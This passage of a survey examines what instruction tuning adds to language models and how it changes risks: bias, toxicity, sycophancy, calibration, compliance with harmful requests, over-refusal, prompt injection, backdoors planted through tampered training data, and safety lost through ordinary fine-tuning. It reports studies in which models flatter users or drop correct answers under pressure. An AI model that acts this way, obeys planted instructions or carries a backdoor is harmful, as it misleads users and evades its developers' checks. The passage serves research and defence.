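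With a program of about 151 kilobytes, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 78.4% on GSM8K, and much larger programs barely improved on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to answer Raghavendra and colleagues, arguing that a good score takes very little information even if the highest scores may take a great deal. They also criticise the output-matrix test, because the changed matrix gives neither a short program nor a high score, and they see no reason to call only that kind of change superficial.

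Their definition makes the hypothesis easier to defend, partly by weakening it. They don't say how short a program or how high a score must be, so it is hard to think of a result that would refute it. Their comparison of training stages also fits the original wording badly. The best GSM8K score they could get from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4% after pretraining and 82.8% after post-training. Post-training made high scores reachable with programs of about 10,000 bits instead of millions or billions, but it also raised the highest score. They acknowledge that the post-training data included training data for the test task.

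*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* suggests that a minimal supervised stage teaches the form of the answer and reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning. The experiments used a single model with one billion parameters, so it is still conjecture that the same pattern extends to larger models and other subjects. If this pattern holds, the hypothesis may describe a short supervised stage fairly well but post-training as a whole badly.

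### The claim that tuned models rely on in-context learning

In-context learning is the ability of a base model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu and colleagues argued that it also accounts for much of what tuned models can do. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, from the same group, developed the argument and tested part of it. It runs as follows:

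1. A base model generally can't solve a complex task from an instruction alone, but a large enough one can do so with examples.
2. When it learns from examples, it extrapolates from patterns in its pretraining data.
3. A tuned model, given only an instruction, does well on the tasks that its base model does well on with examples.
4. Tuning therefore gives easier access to an ability that the base model already has, and the pretraining data limit both models in the same way.

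Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested the third step. They tuned 90 models, based on Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), using 37 of FLAN's tasks. Their tests included tasks from the training set, new tasks from trained clusters, one from a cluster they had left out, and six from BIG-bench. The tuned models' scores without examples correlated significantly with the base models' scores with examples. The choice of tuning tasks also had an effect.

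They also trained some models to write their own examples of a task before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. This checks whether the tuned model has recognised the task, separately from whether it can solve it. They point out that a model's final answer may not depend on the examples it has just written, so the method can't show that tuned models solve tasks this way internally.

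The correlation between the base and tuned models' scores is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because some tasks are harder than others and any two competent models will tend to do well on the easy ones. If a base model scores 40, 60 and 80 on three tasks and its tuned version scores 60, 80 and 100, the correlation is perfect, although tuning has added 20 points on every task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues chose correlation because the tuned model has had far more training data than a prompt can hold, which would make a direct comparison of scores unfair. Their reason is sound, but the correlation leaves open whether the extra training taught the model something new.

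The other steps have problems too. The untuned OPT model scored 82.9 on Story Cloze without examples when the prompt suited it, so a base model sometimes fails to follow an instruction only because of how it is worded. Researchers also disagree about how in-context learning works, so saying that tuned models use it explains less than it seems to. The experiments covered supervised tuning of fairly small models, and the conclusion may not hold for models trained with extensive reinforcement learning. If it did, it would be relevant to how dangerous a tuned model can be compared with its base model.

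### Which findings agree and which conflict

Much of the evidence fits a modest version of both claims, in which pretraining supplies most of the ability and tuning makes it available to a user who gives only an instruction. This evidence includes the very short programs for GSM8K and translation, the correlation between tuned and base models, and FLAN's translation results, where a few examples helped the base model about as much as tuning did. Kung and Peng's results are also compatible with this version, since a model has to produce the right kind of answer before anyone can see its ability.

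Removing instructions greatly reduced performance in FLAN's ablation but barely affected it in Kung and Peng's experiment. The most likely explanation is that instructions matter most when nothing else in the prompt identifies the task. FLAN's test prompts had no examples, so a model trained without instructions had little practice at identifying the task. Kung and Peng's prompts had two examples that identified the task, as the definition does. The experiments also differed in model, size and scoring.

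Researchers disagree about whether tuning does more than give access to abilities the base model already has. If the base model had the whole ability, an optimised prompt should bring out as much from it as from the tuned model. But in Wei and colleagues' prompt-tuning experiment, FLAN kept an eight-point lead even when both models had prompts optimised on full training sets. Raghavendra and colleagues found continued improvement with more data, and a new output matrix could not reproduce all of Llama 2 Chat's gain in mathematics. Both findings also count against the view that tuning only gives access. These results show that tuning can improve an ability beyond what less intensive methods have so far brought out, but not that it creates one from nothing.

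There is less conflict over whether tuned models follow instructions, because the answer depends on the model. A small T5 model may get most of its gain from learning the labels, while the largest Qwen3.5 model gives a wrong answer when asked to. We still need a study that tests both a base model and its tuned version with unusual instructions, on a task cluster held out of tuning, with examples in the base model's prompt. A simpler test for a single model is to restrict its answers to the permitted labels, compare its score with random guessing, and then ask for the opposite answer.

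## How to compare the tuned model's risks with the base model's

Instruction tuning changes how a model responds to requests, so it may change how often the model produces false, biased or hateful text. The developers of the early tuned models commented on this only briefly. Later studies have tested models before and after tuning, and the results differ by risk. Several results also depend on whether the base model could answer the test questions at all.

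### What the developers said about risk

Wei and colleagues named two risks that come from tuning itself. Labelled datasets can contain biases, which the tuned model may carry over to other tasks. Tuned models also take less data and expertise to use, and this wider access could increase both the benefits and the harm. They also suggested that fine-tuning might reduce bias.

The OPT-IML paper says that its models, like other large language models, are still prone to factual errors, toxic language and stereotypes. It asks users to follow responsible practices but does not say which ones.

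To avoid training T0 to produce harmful text, Webson and colleagues left out datasets built from forums and social media, including one of tweets and one from a white supremacist forum. They acknowledged that T0 was still biased, but argued that releasing it added little risk.

### The argument that releasing T0 added little risk

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. All the training data are public.
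2. The base model is public.
3. Dozens of organisations could repeat the work, and the main obstacle is money.
4. Releasing T0 therefore adds little risk, and withholding it would mainly affect individuals and organisations with less funding.

The data and the base model were public. The same argument would not have worked for FLAN, because Google had not released LaMDA-PT. Anyone who received FLAN's parameters would also have gained most of what that 137-billion-parameter model had learned in pretraining.

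The estimate of dozens of organisations is also plausible. One training run of T0 took 27 hours on 512 TPU cores. Pretraining T5 took about 39 times as much computing, 528 hours on 1,024 cores. The prompts took the most human effort, and they were also public.

But the conclusion also assumes that people who might misuse T0 could already get something equally useful. Dozens of well-funded organisations are a much smaller group than everyone who can download a file. Webson and colleagues say that withholding T0 would mostly affect people who could not afford to reproduce it. If release gives those people an ability they could not otherwise have had, it also gives that ability to any of them who intend harm.

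The added risk also depends on whether and when someone else would have repeated the work. If nobody else would have done so for two years, the release brought any misuse forward by two years. The argument is also risky as a general policy, because every developer can compare a new model with the last one released. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the existing risk, each increase looks small, but together they raise the risk by 63%.

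The conclusion was probably right for T0, but there are better reasons for it than the public availability of the ingredients. T0 mostly gave short answers to classic NLP tasks, which are of limited use to someone planning serious harm, and OpenAI was already selling access to the more fluent GPT-3. However, OpenAI could cut off an abusive customer, while a published model can't be recalled. A developer who tunes a much stronger base model can't rely on either reason.

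The right comparison depends on the decision being made, and even a sound argument about marginal risk doesn't settle every question. For example, if a clinic uses a tuned model to answer patients' questions about vaccines, wrong answers harm those patients no matter how many similar models exist.

| Question | Compare the tuned model with |
|---|---|
| What did tuning change? | Its own base model |
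| What does releasing the model add? | Models that people can already get |
| Is the model safe enough for a particular job? | What the job requires |

### What a fair comparison needs

To measure how tuning changes risk, researchers need to test the same base model before and after tuning, just as they would to measure a gain in performance. They also need prompts that both versions can answer, since a model that fails to answer can look harmless.

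WinoBias, a test of gender bias, shows why. Each item asks whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The mechanic gave the receptionist a lift because she had missed the bus." The right answer, the receptionist, fits the stereotype that receptionists are women. If "he" replaces "she", the right answer is still the receptionist, but it goes against the stereotype. The bias score is the model's accuracy on sentences that fit stereotypes minus its accuracy on sentences that go against them.

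Suppose a tuned model gets 80% of the first kind right and 70% of the second, a gap of 10 points. Its base model makes the same judgements but gives a usable answer only 30% of the time, so it scores 24% and 21%, a gap of 3 points. Tuning appears to have more than tripled the bias, although it only made the model give usable answers more often. A base model that guesses at random would have no gap.

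Researchers can avoid this by restricting both models' answers to the two people in the sentence, or by counting only usable answers and reporting how many there were. Solved examples in the base model's prompt also help, if equal numbers fit and contradict the stereotype. Each test needs several wordings, because rewording a prompt can easily change the results more than switching models does.

### T0's own bias tests

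Webson and colleagues tested six versions of T0 on WinoBias, with six prompts each. These are the results for the harder type of sentence, where grammar alone doesn't determine the answer. The first three columns are means over prompts.

| Model | Fits the stereotype | Goes against it | Gap | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 with one prompt per dataset | 73.7 | 60.5 | 13.2 | 18.7 |
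| T0 without reversed tasks | 78.1 | 67.7 | 10.4 | 14.6 |
| T0 | 68.0 | 61.9 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| T0+ | 66.6 | 57.2 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| T0++ | 63.8 | 55.9 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| T0, 3 billion parameters | 82.3 | 70.1 | 12.2 | 20.7 |

All six models did better when the answer fitted a stereotype. The gap shrank from 13.2 to 6.0 points as the number of training prompts grew, but only the first of the two steps supports the conclusion that more varied prompts reduce bias. In that step, accuracy rose on both kinds of sentence, and rose more on those that go against stereotypes. The second step added the reversed tasks, and the gap narrowed only because accuracy fell more on sentences that fit a stereotype (by 10.1 points) than on the others (by 5.8 points).

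The 3-billion-parameter model has twice T0's gap but is more accurate on both kinds of sentence. Which model is fairer depends on whether you judge fairness by the gap or by the number of mistakes. The choice between means and medians also matters, since T0+ has a larger gap than T0 by one and a smaller gap by the other.

These figures cannot show what tuning changed, because the results include no untuned model. Adding T0's base model with the same prompts would probably not have helped much. The base model scored close to chance on Winogrande, a similar test, and might well have shown almost no gap for that reason alone.

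Webson and colleagues also list four troubling answers from T0++, the version with the most training datasets. It answered "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism. It completed a sentence about a man's job with "Architect" and one about a woman's job with "Nanny". These are single answers, chosen because they were bad. The first two may reflect a general tendency to answer "yes", which asking the opposite question ("Is the earth round?") would help to reveal. The four answers show that nobody should rely on T0++ for facts, but not whether its base model was any better.

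OPT-IML's developers tested their models before and after tuning on WinoGender, where the sentences in each pair differ only in the gender of a pronoun. They used a version that turns the sentences into natural language inference questions. Tuning raised the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 53.9 to 72.7, which they present as a result about gender bias. But with the same collection of prompts, accuracy on RTE, an ordinary inference dataset, rose slightly more, from 54.0 to 73.4. The 30-billion-parameter model also gained less on WinoGender (9.7 points) than on RTE (11.4). The simplest explanation is that the models got better at inference. To measure bias, the developers would have had to compare answers for "he" with answers for "she".

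### The same stereotype as a question and as an inference

The form of a test can change the measured bias even when its content stays the same. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Prompt-Based Multi-Task Learning*, Akyürek, Paik and colleagues (2022) wrote BBNLI, a set of inference problems about 16 stereotypes of gender, race and religion. In one problem, the premise is that men outnumber women in many surgical specialties, and the hypothesis is that most patients will prefer male surgeons because of their expertise. The right answer is "neutral" because the premise neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis. The researchers also rewrote every problem as a question about a passage, and swapped the groups to make a version that goes against the stereotype.

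The bias score is

100 × [2 × (E + C) / N − 1] × (1 − accuracy),

where E is the number of times the model accepts a stereotypical hypothesis, C is the number of times it rejects the reversed one, and N is the number of answers that accept or reject anything. A model that answers "neutral" every time has an accuracy of 1 and no measurable bias. T0++ almost never did. With accuracy close to zero, a score of 20 means that about 60% of its answers fitted the stereotype, and a score of 0 means that half did.

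| Form | Mean bias score |
|---|---|
| Inference | 6.79 |
| Question, with T0's training prompts | 19.41 |
| Question, with new prompts | 19.99 |

The question form gave a higher score than the inference form for 13 of the 16 stereotypes. For the stereotype about surgeons, the score was −0.34 in the inference form and 21.55 in the question form. Anyone who tested only the inference form would have concluded that T0++ had no bias about surgeons.

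Akyürek and colleagues point out that T0++ was trained on question answering but not on inference. The new prompts gave the same result as the training prompts, so the particular templates don't explain the effect. But they tested no base model, which leaves at least two explanations. The question-answering datasets may have taught the model these biases, as Wei and colleagues feared. Or the biases may come from pretraining and show up more clearly in a format the model handles well. If the second explanation is right, a model may look more biased after tuning simply because it has become more competent.

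### Toxicity and truthfulness

Tuning can improve a model on one measure of safety and make it worse on another. In their study of damaged instructions, Alajrami and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning on two ordinary datasets, Dolly, which has answers written by people, and GPT4-Alpaca, which has answers written by GPT-4. ToxiGen prompts a model to produce hateful text about particular groups, and its score is the share of outputs that a classifier labels toxic.

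| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA, true and informative | ToxiGen, toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 33.5 | 85.4 |
| Tuned on Dolly | 32.8 | 87.4 |
| Tuned on GPT4-Alpaca | 60.2 | 91.1 |

Tuning on GPT-4's answers made the model much more truthful and somewhat more toxic. The 5.7-point rise in toxicity is larger than it looks, because the share of harmless outputs fell by more than a third, from 14.6% to 8.9%. However, ToxiGen's prompts explicitly request hateful text, so the score mostly reflects whether a model complies with such requests. It is weak evidence of how often the model gives toxic replies to innocent questions.

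The gain in truthfulness came from the GPT-4 data, since Dolly made no real difference. GPT-4 had been through extensive post-training, and its answers may have passed on some of the effects. The gain doesn't hold for every model, since Qwen 2.5 7B scored higher on TruthfulQA before tuning than any of its tuned versions did in the same study.

These datasets consist largely of open-ended requests, so the results apply only loosely to models like T0. The results do show that the answers in the training data can matter more than whether the model was tuned. A developer can't assume that a new collection will have the same side effects as an old one.

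### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them, even when they are wrong. Researchers have usually blamed preference training, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by testing three open models at every published stage of training.

Three tests measured sycophancy, and a higher score on each means more of it. SycEval measures how often the model abandons correct answers about mathematics and medicine when they are disputed. The opinion test measures how often the model sides with the user on questions with two possible answers, after it is told the user's background and beliefs. ELEPHANT covers personal advice and counts replies that validate the user emotionally, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful assumption.

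| Test | Model | Base | After supervised tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | TÜLU 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | TÜLU 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 86.8 |
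| ELEPHANT | TÜLU 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 74.0 |

After supervised tuning, all three models abandoned correct answers less often but sided with users' opinions and validated them more. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that most sycophancy is present before preference training begins.

The opinion test is the best evidence that supervised tuning adds to sycophancy. It has two possible answers, so a model that ignored the user's opinion would agree with it about half the time if the questions were balanced. The base models were already about 21 points above that rate, and tuning added another 8 to 20 points.

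The larger increases on ELEPHANT are harder to interpret because the base models received a plain question-and-answer prompt, while the tuned models received a chat prompt. The researchers also excluded the base models' incoherent replies from scoring. A model that has learned to write like a helpful assistant will also offer sympathy more often than one completing a list of questions and answers. This is still a real change for the user, but some of it may come from the prompt.

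The SycEval result conflicts with *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which finds that base models mostly keep their answers when a user challenges them without giving a reason, while every post-trained version gives them up more often than its base model does. The type of challenge may explain the conflict. SycEval's challenges escalate from simple disagreement to appeals to authority, justifications and citations, and a base model may treat an authoritative text in its prompt as evidence. SycEval also counts only answers that were correct at first, so a weak base model and its tuned version are scored on different sets of questions.

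Counting changed answers can also understate how much a user influences the tuned model. The same study finds that post-training widens the margin by which a model prefers its first answer. Suppose a base model prefers its first answer by 1 unit and a user's opinion shifts that preference by 2 units towards another answer, so the model switches. If the tuned model prefers its first answer by 5 units and the opinion shifts that preference by 3, it keeps its answer even though the user influenced it more. Researchers with access to the probabilities should therefore report the size of the shift as well as the number of switches.

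Measurements inside a model suggest that tuning strengthens a tendency the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using the same phrasing for both. It measures the effect of individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The ten early heads that carried a user's stated opinion most strongly in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The heads that retrieve the correct answer hardly changed.

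None of these studies isolates the effect of tuning on classic NLP tasks. The supervised data for models like those they test consist mostly of chat, reasoning and code. A dataset with one short correct answer per item offers few opportunities for flattery. Tuning one copy of a base model on FLAN's data alone and another on chat data alone would show which kind of data is responsible for the effects they found.

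### Cognitive biases

A bias can come from pretraining but become visible only after tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. For each bias, they compared a neutral prompt with one designed to trigger it. The resulting score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic effect.

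They report three of the biases for two models before and after the models' original tuning. The tuned version of T5 is Flan-T5, trained on the Flan 2022 collection, so the T5 comparison concerns the kind of tuning that FLAN and T0 introduced. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows.

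| Bias | OLMo 7B, base | OLMo 7B, tuned | T5 11B, base | Flan-T5 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

All six of the tuned models' scores differ significantly from zero, but only one of the base models' scores does. On these figures alone, tuning seems to have created the biases.

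To test this, Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model on its own instruction dataset and on the other model's, three times each with different random seeds, and scored the tuned models on all the biases. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models tuned on the same data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets gave the same result. The researchers conclude that pretraining is the main cause of the biases.

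But their result concerns the pattern of biases, not their strength, so it is compatible with the table, where tuning turns scores near zero into large ones. Someone who deploys Flan-T5 has to deal with a belief bias that was not measurable in T5, wherever it originated. The base models may have scored near zero because they couldn't judge whether an argument was valid, in which case their answers would have depended little on anything in the prompt.

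If the base model largely determines which biases appear, replacing one task collection with another is unlikely to remove them. This is a reasonable expectation but not established, because the main experiment used only two base models and approximated full fine-tuning with LoRA.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Poor calibration is a risk because users and automated systems may rely on confident answers. Researchers usually sort answers into bands by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

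ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total.

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can also mislead if researchers use raw label probabilities. In the film-review example, tuning raised the probability of "positive" from 0.2 to 2/3 without making the model better at judging reviews. Suppose that both models are right about two thirds of such reviews. With the raw probabilities, the base model looks underconfident by 47 points, and tuning appears to correct this. If researchers first divide each label's probability by the total for the two labels, both models have a confidence of 2/3, so tuning has not changed their calibration.

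*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* finds wider margins after post-training, which imply greater confidence. Greater confidence is an improvement only if accuracy rises to match. A developer should therefore measure calibration again after every training stage, using the adjusted probabilities and questions from tasks outside the training set.

### From in-context learning to safety

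The claim that tuned models rely on in-context learning, which the previous section examined, has a reassuring implication. If it is true, one might argue as follows:

1. A tuned model does a new task in the same way as a base model that has examples, by extrapolating from patterns in its pretraining data.
2. The prompt therefore determines which task the model does.
3. A tuned model has no hidden abilities that could appear without anyone asking for them, so it has no hidden dangerous ones.

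Even if the first two steps are right, the conclusion applies only to accidents. Someone who wants to misuse a model will ask for the dangerous ability, and instruction tuning makes asking easier. This is the second risk Wei and colleagues named.

The argument also wrongly assumes that developers know about any ability that needs a prompt. Such an ability can stay hidden until somebody finds the right prompt. Changing the prompt alone considerably raised the untuned OPT model's score on Story Cloze, and a program of a few hundred bytes more than doubled Olmo 3's score on school mathematics. Testing these models only with ordinary instructions would have missed much of what they could do.

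In-context learning doesn't make abilities predictable either. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This definition doesn't mention how the ability works. If only large models can learn a complex task from examples, as the argument about in-context learning assumes, the next model may learn tasks that the current one can't. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats in-context learning as a separate but closely related phenomenon. It warns that models may unexpectedly acquire dangerous abilities, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities or manipulating people.

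By late 2026, leading language models can find security flaws and persuade people effectively, so these abilities are no longer theoretical. They have also been through extensive reinforcement learning, which can strengthen behaviour that no dataset contains, so the first step of the argument applies poorly to them.

T0 and FLAN have no comparable abilities because their base models were weak by current standards. Tuning a much stronger base model on the same datasets would produce a model with much of that base model's knowledge. Developers therefore need to test both the base model and the tuned version for dangerous abilities, using the best prompts and examples they can find for the base model.

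## Risks that instruction tuning can add, and how to reduce them

T0's developers kept hateful text out of their training data, but a tuned model can give harmful answers even if it never trained on any. It may have learned to answer every request, somebody may have tampered with the task collection, or the tuning may have weakened refusals that the model learned earlier.

### Harmful requests

In a collection like FLAN's, nearly every instruction is paired with an answer that carries it out. Training therefore makes the model more likely to do what a prompt asks, but gives it almost no examples of declining.

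In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 examples from Alpaca and gave it malicious instructions. They judged 44 of the first 50 replies unsafe. When asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, the model tended to say no, but it would still write an argument for the claim when told to.

The researchers then added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to the 20,000 ordinary ones. Each paired a harmful request with a safe reply written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, usually a refusal. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Scores on other tests hardly changed. In the table, the AlpacaEval score is the share of replies that a model judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

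| Safety examples added | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 34.8 | 79.7 | 30.2 |
| 500 | 77.1 | 34.8 | 79.5 | 34.2 |
| 1,000 | 77.2 | 35.2 | 79.3 | 30.8 |
| 2,000 | 77.1 | 34.6 | 79.3 | 33.0 |

Training on safety examples also made the model too cautious about harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. With 2,000 safety examples, it was too cautious on more than half of 50 such prompts from a test called XSTest. The rate for ordinary requests would be much lower, because XSTest's prompts are designed to provoke this mistake. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their safety data contained too few harmless look-alikes, so adding some with helpful answers is an obvious remedy to try.

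Safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I…?") gave less protection against harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…") than safety examples phrased as instructions did. Developers should therefore write safety examples in every form users are likely to use.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which safety examples work best, using the same kind of mixture with Llama 2 7B. They found that refusals of harmful requests reduced harm more than other safe replies did. They then compared a random selection of safety examples with one of only such refusals, spread evenly over different kinds of harm. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe replies to prompts designed to get past refusals. Without safety data, the rate was about 58%.

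| Safety examples added | Random selection | Balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helped most with 100 or 150 examples, but quantity mattered more, since 250 random examples beat 150 selected ones. Beyond 500, harm fell slowly while refusals of harmless requests kept rising. A few hundred examples therefore look like a sensible starting point for a collection of this size. (The paper's abstract credits 0.05% additional data with a 41% drop in harmfulness, but that result took 100 examples in 20,000, which is 0.5%.)

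Obeying harmful requests is the risk most closely tied to instruction tuning, although any training that rewards helpfulness can produce it. A base model can also write harmful text when given a suitable opening to continue. Neither study tested the untuned model, so they don't show how much of the harm tuning added. They do show that a model tuned without safety examples usually complies with harmful requests, and that correcting this takes little effort.

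### Instructions inside documents

A model may also obey text that the user only wanted it to process. Suppose a user asks for a French translation of an email that contains the sentence "Write a poem about the sea." The model should translate that sentence, but it may write a poem instead. This is a nuisance when it happens by accident, but it becomes a security problem when somebody plants a command in a web page or an email, an attack that researchers call prompt injection.

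The training format helps explain the weakness. A template joins the instruction and the input into one string, and the loss does not give either part authority over the other. Inputs such as film reviews and news stories rarely contain commands, so a model trained on a classic task collection gets little practice at treating commands in the input as text to process rather than instructions to follow.

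One remedy is to train the model on examples in which the input contains a command and the target output treats it as text to process, like any other sentence. Too much of this training could make the model ignore documents that users sometimes do want it to follow, such as a file of formatting rules. Clear markers around the input help only if the model has learned to use them. Developers should also limit what the model can do, for example by requiring a person's approval before it sends a message. This slows the work but prevents some of the damage even when the training fails.

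The weakness affects every model that reads instructions and data in the same prompt, however it was trained to follow instructions. Safety examples like those Bianchi and colleagues used don't address it, because the planted command may be one that would be harmless coming from the user, such as "Forward this message."

### Tampered training data

An open call for templates, like the one behind T0, lets strangers write part of the training data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two possible results of tampering with that data. It can shift the model's behaviour generally, which ordinary safety tests may reveal, or it can plant a backdoor, so that the model misbehaves only when the prompt meets some condition. A standard benchmark will probably miss a backdoor because its prompts don't meet the condition.

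A large collection offers limited protection against tampering. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that the number of tampered examples needed to compromise a model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows (cited in *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026). If 200 examples were enough, to use an invented figure, they would make up 1% of a collection of 20,000 examples but only about 0.001% of the 15 million in Flan 2022. A reviewer who reads a random sample would almost certainly find some in the small collection and none in the large one.

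A small share of bad data can make a model much less safe, even when nobody has tampered with the data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics and translation, and found that it answered an average of 20.2% of harmful requests. When they added 1% of supposed safety data, roughly 70 to 100 examples per task, drawn at random from a dataset called BeaverTails, the average rose to 59.2%. They blame noisy examples. BeaverTails labels both safe and unsafe answers, so a random draw may well have included unsafe ones. Someone poisoning the data deliberately would be unlikely to need many more examples.

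The effect varies between models. In Li and colleagues' experiments, some attacks that had worked on older models were much less effective on recent open ones. A backdoor technique that others had reported to transfer almost perfectly between languages in larger models failed entirely in models with one to four billion parameters. A developer therefore can't use one model's published attack success rate to infer how vulnerable another model is.

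Screening training data can catch explicitly harmful examples if the screening tool is good enough. For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues ran 100 such examples through three standard moderation tools, which flagged 4% to 17% of the instructions and 17% to 27% of the answers. GPT-4, given a detailed description of prohibited uses, flagged all 100. Having a strong model read every example is therefore worth the expense, but it means inspecting data that a customer may want to keep private.

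Reading the training data is less useful when each example looks innocent. Earlier research found that tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients, the parameter changes that an example would cause in training, could identify such data. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the tuned model's harmful answers. An insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, where guessing would give 50%. Because the method also needs a model that already gives harmful answers, and samples of those answers, it is more useful for tracing a known fault than for approving new training data.

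No single check is enough. Li and colleagues found that defences applied at one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks made at another, so clean instruction data can't compensate for a tampered base model. Developers can limit the damage by recording who contributed each example, capping how much each contributor supplies, and reviewing submissions as Super-NaturalInstructions did. This takes time and will put some volunteers off.

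All training on outside data, including pretraining, carries this risk. Instruction tuning is especially exposed because many of its collections depend on volunteers and because models learn a task from very few examples, whether or not the contributor is honest.

### Safeguards lost through harmless training

Many developers now start from a finished chat model, which has already learned to refuse harmful requests. Further tuning can undo some of that training even if every new example is harmless. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 by tuning two chat models on Alpaca and on Dolly, the dataset of human-written answers. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions before and after tuning. The table gives the share of replies that a GPT-4 judge rated as the worst possible.

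| Model | Tuned on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

These models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations that researchers have proposed, including that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply and a small part of the model's parameters. If so, ordinary tuning could easily overwrite the safety training.

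Another possibility is that the model still recognises a harmful request but has become more willing to comply. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to DataRx, examined this in Llama 3 8B. After tuning on harmless data, the model's internal representations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. A measure of compliance changed much more. It was based on the difference between the model's activations when it complies with a harmful request and when it refuses. This fits Bianchi and colleagues' observation that a model may reject a claim and still argue for it on request.

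### Which harmless data do the damage

DataShield scores each training example by how far it would push the model towards compliance. If v is the compliance direction, h(y′) the model's average activation over the target answer and h(y) its activation for its own answer, the score is

(h(y′) − h(y)) · v.

In practice, the method saves time by approximating h(y) from the end of the prompt. In Dolly, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples often involved brainstorming or open questions, and their answers tended to be long. The 1,000 lowest-scoring examples were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a given passage.

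That is encouraging for anyone who tunes on classic NLP tasks, but tuning on these tasks still carries risk. In the DataRx experiments, Llama 3 answered 15% to 21% of harmful requests after tuning only on multiple-choice medical questions, pronoun resolution or sentence completion. The same group's DataShield paper reports a rate of about 7% on the same three tests for the model before this tuning.

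To identify risky data, Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public collection that includes FLAN data, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers. The highest-scoring 20% included a disproportionate share of simple coding requests, arithmetic word problems, and transcripts in which a software tool had failed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce immediate compliance, whereas Zhang and colleagues suspect that long, open-ended answers add risk. The highest-scoring group also included 22% of the FLAN examples, so classic tasks did not appear safer by this measure. Reddy and colleagues call their patterns suggestive. Testing which kinds of example add risk would require removing one kind at a time and retraining.

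### Removing the risky examples

Zhang and colleagues used DataShield's scores to remove the riskiest 20% of examples from samples of 10,000, then tuned on the rest. The table shows the average share of harmful answers across three tests.

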